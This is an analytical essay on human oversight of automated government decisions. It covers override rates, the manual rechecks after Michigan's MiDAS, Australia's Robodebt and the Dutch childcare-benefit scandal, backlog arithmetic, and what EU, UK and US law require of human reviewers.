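Poland's job-centre algorithm and Spain's VioGén are the usual examples of officials rarely overriding software. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer another attack. The most quoted figures are that Polish advisers changed the algorithm's category in fewer than one case in a hundred, and that Spanish police kept VioGén's risk level in about 95 percent of cases. Both figures circulate largely at second hand and need checking against the two governments' own records before anyone relies on them. Even if they are only roughly right, these overrides were much rarer than in Allegheny County, where workers did not investigate about a third of the referrals that the software there had marked for investigation.

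Time is probably one factor in how often officials correct algorithmic advice. An Allegheny call worker spent 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its paperwork, and a Douglas County team spent 12 minutes on a case. Polish advisers had heavy workloads, and an adviser with people waiting will tend to accept a category that looks tolerable.

Officials also differ in how much they know apart from the software's output. Allegheny workers had spoken to the caller and could read the family's records, including those the software had misread. According to Cheng and colleagues, a further protection was that the worker made her own assessment and recommendation before running the tool, then passed everything to a supervisor for the final decision. In Poland and Spain, officials entered answers to a questionnaire and the software scored them. An official could learn little from the score about the answers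 that she did not already know, and she had less reason to compare it with anything else. But she had usually met the person and might know things that the questionnaire left out.

Officials also have to notice an error before they can correct it. A score of 3 for a family with a thick file looks wrong at once. Caseworkers in Douglas County guessed the score before looking, so they noticed when they had guessed 8 and the screen displayed 15. It is much harder to see that an algorithm has put a job seeker in the wrong group, out of three, because no document in the file states the right one. If the job seeker is still unemployed months later, the adviser can't tell whether he needed different help or would have struggled anyway.

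Officials probably also consider who will have to explain the decision if it goes badly. If a hotline worker does not recommend an investigation and the child is harmed, she is unlikely to escape blame by pointing to a low score, so she has reason to look beyond it. In some Polish job centres, by contrast, managers feared that their superiors would question overrides. A Spanish officer who lowers a woman's risk level would have to answer for that decision if the woman's former partner then attacked her. Keeping or raising the software's level is safer for the officer, whether or not that level is right.

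Haim and Vaithianathan propose that an agency investigate every high-scoring referral by default, unless the team gives reasons for departing from the score. This would probably make officials follow the tool more often. It would also make the override rate a worse guide to what they think, since some would agree with the score just to avoid writing reasons.

These explanations are reasonable but largely untested. The Allegheny researchers could not vary the workers' access to records or the approval rule to see which mattered, and the Polish and Spanish systems differ from the hotline in many other ways. Selection may also play a part. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for disclosing the fault, which organisations rarely do. A county that publishes its mistakes and lets researchers study its staff may also encourage those staff to disagree with an algorithm.

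### What an override rate leaves out

A low override rate can mean that officials are complacent or that the software is rarely wrong. If the software gets one case in a hundred wrong, attentive officials would override it about once in a hundred cases. Officials who never opened a file would override it less often, but a manager who saw only a low rate could not tell the two offices apart without knowing how many outputs were wrong. The Allegheny studies are useful because of the recalculated scores, but even those did not reveal what share of the errors officials caught.

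Officials can also correct a system without overriding it. An adviser who expects the algorithm to put a job seeker in the wrong group could change questionnaire answers until it assigns the right one. The records would show that the adviser agreed with the software. This is a poor way to correct the system because it leaves the agency with false data, and the agency doesn't learn that its staff disagree.

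A high override rate can also mislead, because officials who trust the software still have to reject some recommendations when it recommends more investigations than their office can carry out. Allegheny County investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after it introduced its tool, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more. Some overrides will also be mistakes. Others may be correct even when they contradict an accurate score, because the hotline tool predicts what will happen to a child over two years, while the worker has to decide whether this call justifies a visit now. Counting overrides therefore cannot establish whether they improve decisions overall.

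The biggest gap in this research is that none of these studies measured whether the same official caught fewer errors in her third year with a system than in her first. The glitch studies cover less than two years of work with the tool, and the Douglas County recordings began soon after the county introduced its score. Haim and Vaithianathan had about 20 months of data, but their screeners served only a few times a month, in teams whose members kept changing.

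## What happened when agencies had to redo automated decisions by hand?

In 2016 and 2017, staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency rechecked 62,784 findings of benefit fraud. Software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) had made or started all of them between October 2013 and August 2015. Redoing nearly all of a system's outputs by hand comes much closer to establishing how many are wrong than counting overrides does. It can also give some idea of how many errors a reviewer could have caught.

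### How MiDAS found fraud

*Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, federal judge David Lawson's ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, explains how the software worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages employers had paid and the benefits a person had claimed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer in time (10 days online, 14 on paper), MiDAS made a default finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant had indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and took unpaid sums from tax refunds and wages.

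The agency also averaged wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay comes to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked the whole time and hidden it.

Staff could make the fraud decision instead of the software, but they applied the same "logic trees", fixed sequences of if-then rules. An examiner opened a fraud case on Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She had stopped reading the agency's letters there because she was no longer claiming benefits. Because she did not reply, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Under these rules, the result would have been the same however carefully the examiner worked.

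In another claimant's case, an agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the decision. But each stage in the file was marked "batch", the label for an automatic step, and the stages had changed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency's consultants had suggested that MiDAS only recommend a decision. An examiner would then have read the file and reviewed the recommendation, but would have needed a manager's approval to reject it. According to Justia's summary of the 2023 appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible.

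### Who noticed

Lawson recounts in *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015 because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. Moffet-Massey testified that, apart from occasional minor problems, the system "did what we thought it was to do."

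Signs also appeared outside the agency. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a FOX 17 (2016) report on a state audit. The US Department of Labor was reviewing the agency that year. In September it told Moffet-Massey that an automated system may not make a fraud determination, and in November it formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

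In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) uses MiDAS to argue that governments can start such systems with one decision but need years of outside pressure to reverse them. He counts nine years of court rulings and legislation, ending with a $20 million settlement in 2024. This timeline is right about compensation but misleading about the software, which the agency switched off after less than two years, partly because its own staff had complained. Most of the remaining time went to repairing the damage.

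### What the recheck found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began rechecking cases in 2016. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit over the automated fraud findings. The agreement codified the practices the agency had adopted after August 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings.

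The agency took a while to establish how many cases there were. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The following May, the agency said there were roughly 50,000. The final count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), was 62,784 cases that staff had rechecked plus 4,955 already settled on appeal.

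Staff reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 rechecked cases that software alone had decided. (The often-quoted 93 percent comes from the partial review of 2016.) Staff also reversed 44 percent of the other 22,589 cases, which the software had started and then referred to an investigator. Altogether, they reversed about 44,000 findings, and the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

The investigators may have reduced errors, but they didn't necessarily cut the error rate roughly in half, because the cases they handled probably differed from those the software settled alone. A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency reported that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

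The 44 percent figure also does not mean that the investigators were unusually careless. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had gone back to making fraud decisions by hand, administrative judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency decisions that came before them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong and hearings bring out new facts. But they suggest that many decisions made by hand would not have been upheld on review either.

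### How much was complacency?

The best evidence is a breakdown from partway through the review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases in which staff were involved to some extent in the original determination. By early May 2017, staff had reversed 6,872 of these for the following reasons.

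| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Could an attentive reviewer have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Perhaps, but averaging was agency practice |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | Only by contacting the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | No |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Probably, in at least some cases |
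| An appeal body sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Cases with no overpayment are the most likely to reflect complacency, because this kind of fraud requires an overpayment. There were about 340 of them, just over 2 percent of the cases rechecked, and some may have looked like overpayments when the investigator had the file. But investigators who never opened a file would sometimes have reached the right answer by luck, and the recheck would not have detected this. The figures can't prove that investigators were attentive, but inattention explains few of the reversals.

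Investigators may also have lacked information that the agency should have had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, based on records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, points to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS. The system often accused people without all the information it needed. A reviewer who relied on the same imported data could have missed the error even after reading all of it.

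### Australia refunded debts instead of rechecking them

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake by averaging income over a whole year. Since 2004 the welfare department had compared people's reported income with tax records, which produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so riskiest cases because they lacked the resources to check the rest by hand. In 2016 the government replaced most of this work with software that could issue 20,000 notices a week. If recipients did not supply their actual earnings, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

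Recipients noticed the problem first and complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who recommended in April 2017 that the department reassess the debts. The scheme continued, with changes, until a legal challenge led the government to concede in November 2019 that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The government abolished the scheme in May 2020.

Because the method was unlawful, the government could cancel the debts without working out what each person had earned. It promised to refund 470,000 of them in full. By the end of July 2020, about nine weeks after the announcement, it had refunded A$224 million to more than 145,000 people. At the old manual rate of 20,000 investigations a year, reviewing 470,000 debts would have taken more than 23 years.

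Refunding everyone means that some people get back money they did owe. The government made a similar choice in October 2022, when it in effect forgave the debts of 197,000 people whose cases were still under review. At the old rate, those reviews would have taken almost ten years. By then, making people wait for an exact answer would probably have done more harm than forgiving some debts that people did owe.

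Reviewer complacency is a weak explanation for Robodebt, because the scheme had removed most of the human review. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. In a passage quoted by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the commissioner found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". That is a serious failing by senior officials, but it is different from a caseworker growing used to correct output. The commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, also described the system as rigid, because its rules, once coded, stayed in place until a person changed them.

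The Australian Government's *Government Response* promised to put people "back at the centre of human services". An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that the country still lacked the legal framework and monitoring body the commission had called for. It also described newer automated assessments in which a reviewer can order a fresh assessment, but the system again makes the final decision. If that is right, those reviewers may have the knowledge and time to take over a case but no authority to do so.

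### The Dutch childcare-benefit cases

Redoing decisions by hand takes much longer when an agency tries to establish what happened to each family, as the Dutch recovery shows. The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back an entire year's childcare benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose which applications officials would check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation for an application's high score.

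Officials did review the cases, but they didn't know why the software had scored them as suspicious. An official in that position has to search the whole file for a problem, and most files contain some small irregularity. Officials also applied a very strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019, so a better-informed reviewer might still have demanded the money back.

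The government began compensating parents in 2020. Individual assessments went so slowly that it soon offered each recognised victim a flat €30,000, with a fuller assessment to follow. Close to 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Full assessments, objections and claims for further damage were still going on that year. These figures are rounded, and the finance ministry's latest progress report should have more exact ones.

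The flat payment helped because it separated the fairly quick question of whether the state had wronged a parent from the slower one of how much the parent had lost. Working out the loss can mean reconstructing more than ten years of benefits, debts and forced sales. If a full assessment took 40 hours, 40,000 assessments would take 1,000 people a year, assuming each person worked 1,600 hours.

### Four causes

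People often describe all three scandals as failures of "human oversight", but this covers several different problems with different remedies.

| Cause | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency provided no human review | Yes, in 40,195 rechecked cases | Largely, after 2016 | No, officials checked the applications that the model helped to select |
| Reviewers lacked information | Yes, about weekly wages and because of faulty data | Yes, about actual fortnightly earnings | Yes, about the reasons for a score |
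| Reviewers stopped looking | Possible in a small share of cases | Little sign of it | Not established |
| The agency had too few skilled people | Not shown for the original decisions | Yes, before automation | Yes, during the recovery |

Telling staff to be more vigilant helps only if they have stopped checking, and of the possible causes, that one has the least evidence in these cases. Staff who lack weekly wage figures need better data, and the Dutch officials needed to see the reasons for a score. An agency with no reviewers has to hire some or stop making that kind of decision.

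Many of the errors fit none of the four causes well. Michigan's examiners applied logic trees that treated silence as fraud, and Dutch officials applied a rule that turned small mistakes into huge debts. Even with a complete file, plenty of time and good judgement, these reviewers could still have produced the wrong result, because their agency required it. They lacked the authority to depart from the rule, or a superior willing to change it. Geskey's testimony suggests that at least one person in Michigan had asked for a change.

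These cases also provide no good evidence that using the software had eroded anyone's skill. MiDAS decided fraud cases for less than two years, while the accounting firm's staff relied on their depreciation software for seven. In Australia, the shortage of investigators came before Robodebt and was one of the reasons for it. These agencies struggled to redo decisions mainly because software had made so many of them.

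### How long a backlog takes to clear

Michigan's progress report shows that staff rechecked 14,454 cases between the start of 2017 and 3 May, which works out to about 830 a week. At that pace, the remaining 13,500 or so of the original 28,000 cases would have taken another 16 weeks, until late August. The agency hoped to finish by the end of July and announced on 11 August that it had finished. But its final count for this group was only 22,589, so the early finish doesn't show that staff had sped up.

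Neither of the agency's two reports on the recheck from 2017 gives the number of reviewers. If each case took one hour and each reviewer had 30 hours a week for this work, 830 cases would have needed about 28 reviewers. At three hours a case, they would have needed 83. An agency that has never timed the work by hand can't tell how many reviewers it would need.

At the same pace of 830 cases a week, the agency would have struggled to recheck a larger backlog. It had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022, after the surge of pandemic claims, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news outlet that reported on a later state audit. Those would have taken more than 18 years. This is only an indication of scale, because they were not the same kind of case and the agency could close some by rule.

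Michigan's old fraud findings were a fixed pile, since MiDAS had stopped adding to it. An agency that loses its software has to deal with new cases as well, and the time to clear the backlog is then

weeks = backlog ÷ (staff × cases per person per week − new cases per week).

Suppose an office has a backlog of 28,000 cases and receives 600 new ones a week.

| Team | Cases decided per week | Weekly cut in the backlog | Time to clear it |
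|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reviewers deciding 25 cases each | 1,000 | 400 | 70 weeks |
| 40 reviewers deciding 30 cases each | 1,200 | 600 | 47 weeks |
| 30 reviewers deciding 25 cases each | 750 | 150 | 187 weeks |
| 10 experts deciding 50 cases each | 500 | None, it grows by 100 | Never |

The first team needs 24 of its 40 reviewers to keep up with new cases, which leaves 16 to work on the backlog. Losing ten people, a quarter of the team, leaves only six for the backlog, so clearing it takes more than two and a half times as long. The ten experts work twice as fast as anyone in the first team, but they can only do the work of 20 reviewers, so they fall further behind every week.

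Reviewers' skill also affects how quickly the backlog clears. Making all 40 reviewers a fifth faster has the same effect as hiring eight more. Accuracy saves time too, because wrong decisions come back for review. If a tenth of the first team's decisions come back, the backlog shrinks by 300 cases a week instead of 400 and takes 93 weeks to clear instead of 70.

Hiring is slow to help because someone has to train the new staff. If five of the 40 reviewers stop deciding cases to do this, the weekly cut drops to 275 until the newcomers become useful. An office that waits for a breakdown before hiring will therefore slow down when speed matters most. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) makes the related point that agencies buy these systems to produce decisions in large numbers, and that overseeing them in general still takes staff, time and money to match.

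### When the system goes down without warning

In all three recoveries, the agencies had already stopped the disputed practice and could take months to plan. Staff have no such time after a cyberattack. Hackney Council in London lost many of its systems to ransomware in October 2020, and some services did not return to normal until 2022. Few figures seem to exist on how many claims staff decided by hand each week after this and similar attacks, or how many they got wrong, so it is not known how far accuracy falls when caseworkers suddenly lose their software. A cyberattack can also cut off the records, and without them even a caseworker who remembers every rule may be unable to decide a claim.

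Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, reports that Michigan's unemployment agency closed its website, phone lines and local offices from 2 to 9 November 2026 for a planned move of its records to a new system, MiUI. The agency did not try to serve the public by hand during the move. People who could not confirm their eligibility that week could do so afterwards, although their payments might be late.

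Postponing the work for a week was probably sensible, but catching up takes longer than the closure itself. If an office can normally handle 10 percent more cases than it receives, a one-week outage takes ten weeks to make up, and a one-month outage takes most of a year.

Michigan's new unemployment system, MiUI, is now running. State law prohibits the state from basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. Officials nevertheless hope to automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Staff would then get less practice with ordinary claims, which would be most of what they had to decide if the system failed.

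The launch of MiUI has already created some manual work. According to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026), some workers may receive notices that they confirmed their eligibility late, because of the closure or the change from a two-week to a one-week schedule. The agency has promised to review each case individually and expects to find that most of these workers were not late or had a good reason.

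## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Michigan now forbids fraud findings that rest solely on a discrepancy found by a computer. The European Union has applied a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect.

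The article allows an organisation to automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly depend on legal authorisation. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, allows agencies to make decisions automatically.

A breach is easiest to establish when nobody took part in the decision. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in October 2026, partly because Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. If an employee had clicked "confirm" each time, the authority would have had to judge whether the click made any difference.

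Article 22 doesn't specify how much the human reviewer must do. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

### When a score is already the decision

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA argued that it did not make decisions because it only supplied scores to banks. The German court that referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

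The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it.

The same reasoning could apply to a job centre. If advisers accept nearly every category that an algorithm assigns, the algorithm's assignment may be the decision, even though an adviser signs the form. But near-total agreement can also mean that attentive advisers are using an accurate system, and the Court did not explain how to tell the difference. To show that its officials make the decisions, an agency would need evidence of what they considered when they agreed with the algorithm.

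### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system.

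Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the agency that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An agency that assigns oversight to an untrained clerk, or forbids reviewers to override the system, would break this rule.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that Article 14 gives the duty to the wrong party. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency sets officials' workload and the penalties for disagreeing with the system, which also affect how much officials rely on it.

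Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also quote an earlier opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people who work with AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The recitals in the final version of the Act, which explain its purpose, no longer mention automation bias.

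These duties do not yet apply to benefits agencies. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into compliance, but an agency relying on that date should check that it still stands.

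The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. This would probably exclude the Swedish agencies' rule-based software and a European copy of MiDAS or Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR still covers such systems, however simple, but has none of the AI Act's detail about training and support.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the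 result.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data, including health data. Without explicit consent, an agency can fully automate a decision that uses such data only if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This matters for disability benefits, which usually depend on medical evidence.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as a risk score. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of case have meaningful human involvement and which do not.

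The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. As the law firm Burges Salmon summarises it, a reviewer has to

- look at the decision while it can still be changed
- be able to alter the outcome
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

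The human reviewer has to examine every decision. An agency that spot-checks only a tenth of its decisions would have to treat the rest as solely automated and provide the safeguards the law requires for them.

A decision can become solely automated in law without any change to the software. Suppose an official reads every file in her first year, but by her third year confirms each refusal within seconds. The later refusals are probably solely automated. Claimants are then entitled to the safeguards, but the agency still believes an official decides, so it may not provide them. The ICO found a similar problem in recruitment. According to Inside Privacy, many employers described their tools as decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement.

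The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would fall outside that category if an official had an override button but never looked at the case.

### What if an official merely adopts the output?

English courts can also review decisions under principles older than data protection law. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary ordered a newly elected council to carry out the previous council's plan to replace its grammar schools. The new council wanted to keep them, but he doubted that it could select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to help. He had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable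 steps to get the information needed to answer it.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. If Huq is right, an English council that knew as little about its software's errors as the Dutch municipality that uses Avola could have trouble defending a decision that depended heavily on that software.

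However, in a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, since information about a system's reliability becomes more central as the authority relies more on that system. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, sees signs of a more demanding duty in a recent immigration detention case, so the standard may already vary with what is at stake.

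A court could also find that the official had not made the decision at all. When Parliament gives discretion to a particular person or body, they must not hand it to someone else without authority or apply a policy so rigidly that they ignore the individual case. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, cites a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. He suggests that automation could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. These conditions are almost the same as those in the 2018 EU guidelines. He also thinks courts should examine whether the official considered how accurately the system works in live use.

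*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) says that adopting the system's output without thought "probably amounts to a breach". The courts had not yet applied the principles of judicial review to automation bias when Kazim and Tomlinson examined the subject in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023).

The main difficulty is proving that the official merely adopted the output. If she overlooked a doctor's letter, the claimant can point to the letter without having to prove why she missed it. Proving that she had stopped checking altogether is much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson think the evidence is most likely to be in data on patterns of decisions, which agencies often do not collect or publish.

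Even with such data, a court would need to know how often the software is wrong. Suppose an official has accepted its output 400 times in a row. If the software gets 2 percent of cases wrong, an attentive reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors would have such a run less than one time in a hundred, so the record would be strong evidence that the official wasn't checking. If the software were wrong only once in 225 cases, the same reviewer would have such a run about one time in three, and the record would be only weak evidence.

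### The US memorandum and the surveillance towers

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. These safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and an opportunity to appeal (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*). An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

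The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has decided that several tools the memorandum presumes to be high-impact are not, on the grounds that it does not fully rely on their output. One is a border surveillance tower that detects moving objects, identifies which are likely to be people, and alerts border agents. Froude reports the department's explanation that the AI only signals the presence of something it has learned to recognise, and an agent then decides what to do.

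Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even an encounter that doesn't lead to an arrest can seriously affect a migrant.

The disagreement depends largely on which decision counts. If it is the arrest, an agent on the spot has seen the person and can learn things the tower did not detect. If it is the decision to send agents, the alert may be nearly the only reason for it. The memorandum's wording favours Froude here, because an output can be "a principal basis" without being the only one. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the British regulator, warns that an organisation which misidentifies the decision can also look for human involvement at the wrong point.

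Froude's broader claim, that people cannot review an AI's output independently because seeing it influences them, is weaker. Caseworkers in Douglas County almost never changed their minds after seeing a risk score, and call workers in Allegheny County departed from many scores. Some influence is not enough to make an output a principal basis for a decision. DHS would have a better defence if it showed how often its agents reject the tower's alerts and what other evidence they use, rather than only noting that an agent is present.

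### Does the line between human and automated decisions make sense?

Article 22 of the GDPR, its British replacement and the DHS's reading of M-25-21 all give great weight to whether a person made the decision. Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue in *Automation Bias in Public Administration* (2024) that this division between human and automated decisions ignores psychology. The law values human decisions because it expects a person to treat the case fairly and catch mistakes. An official who relies too heavily on a system's output does neither, but her decision still counts as human. Ruschemeier and Hondrich want the law to draw on psychological research and pay attention to how systems are built.

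Ruschemeier's earlier paper, *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023), adds that the risk is greater where people routinely make many similar decisions, as in benefits administration. Decision-support software also affects many more people than a single biased official could, so a gap in the law that looks small in one case can affect a whole caseload.

The SCHUFA ruling and the UK's "meaningful" test meet part of this objection, since under both, a human signature does not settle whether a decision is automated. Both still give a yes-or-no answer, although reliance varies by degree. But if the law treated every assisted decision as automated, it would not account for the officials who do correct their software. It would also give agencies less reason to let officials exercise judgement, because doing so would not change their legal duties.

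A rule that applies only to fully automated decisions can encourage an agency to add a human reviewer mainly to avoid the rule. Ben Green has argued that such oversight can make flawed systems look legitimate. The incentive is probably stronger in the EU, where a fully automated decision is allowed only under an exception, than in the UK, where it usually needs only safeguards.

### Presence, authority, competence and proof

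The rules differ most in what they require beyond the presence of a person.

| Rule | Presence | Authority | Competence | Proof that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Needed to keep a decision from being solely automated | To change the decision | To change the decision, after considering all relevant data | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk AI | To override the output and stop the system | Training, competence and support | No, though overseers must be able to detect anomalies |
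| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft guidance | In every decision that is not to count as solely automated | To alter the outcome | Training in the system's logic and limits | Records of involvement, but not of errors caught |
| *Tameside* and the rules on discretion | The person or body that Parliament chose, or an authorised official | Freedom to depart from a policy or advice | Enough information to decide rationally | No routine proof; a claimant has to show a legal error |
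| M-25-21 | Does not by itself settle whether AI is high-impact | Appeals for people affected by high-impact AI | Staff training for high-impact AI | No |

The laws cover authority best of the four parts of readiness, and they cover knowledge fairly well. But much of the training they require is about the system, so officials can understand a model's limits and still not know which income counts under the law they are applying.

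These rules address time only indirectly. The AI Act sets no minimum, but an agency could hardly claim to give "necessary support" under the Act if it allows three minutes for a six-minute check. The rules barely address practice. Competence might include the ability to decide a case without the software, but none of them expressly requires an agency to test that ability. The EDPS's voluntary checklist, however, covers both practice and workload.

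Laux and Ruschemeier give one reason lawmakers might hesitate to demand proof that reviewers catch errors. For many decisions, nobody can establish the correct answer with certainty, so nobody can be sure that automation bias caused a wrong one. This problem is serious for predictions about child abuse but less so for benefit calculations, where an expert with the payslips can usually work out the right amount. The law could require agencies to measure how often reviewers catch errors in benefit calculations without demanding the same for every kind of judgement.

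### Who takes the blame?

If the law requires a human reviewer but not the conditions for a real review, the reviewer may take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

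The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. An agency that uses such a system can in turn blame the official who approved the decision. Her signature may have kept the decision out of the stricter legal category, so the agency benefits from it even if she had no time to read the file.

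In judicial review, the public authority remains legally responsible, and a court that finds a decision unlawful will normally set it aside rather than punish the reviewing official. The official could still face a disciplinary hearing or press criticism. Article 26 of the AI Act may help once it applies, because it makes the agency responsible for giving reviewers authority, training and support. An official who had all of these, and enough time, but never opened the file would still be at fault, for the reasons that apply to negligence generally.

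Consultants proposed a design for Michigan's MiDAS in which an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a fraud finding. This could have created a moral crumple zone, because if a finding was wrong, the file would have named the examiner who let it through, even though she could not have stopped it on her own.

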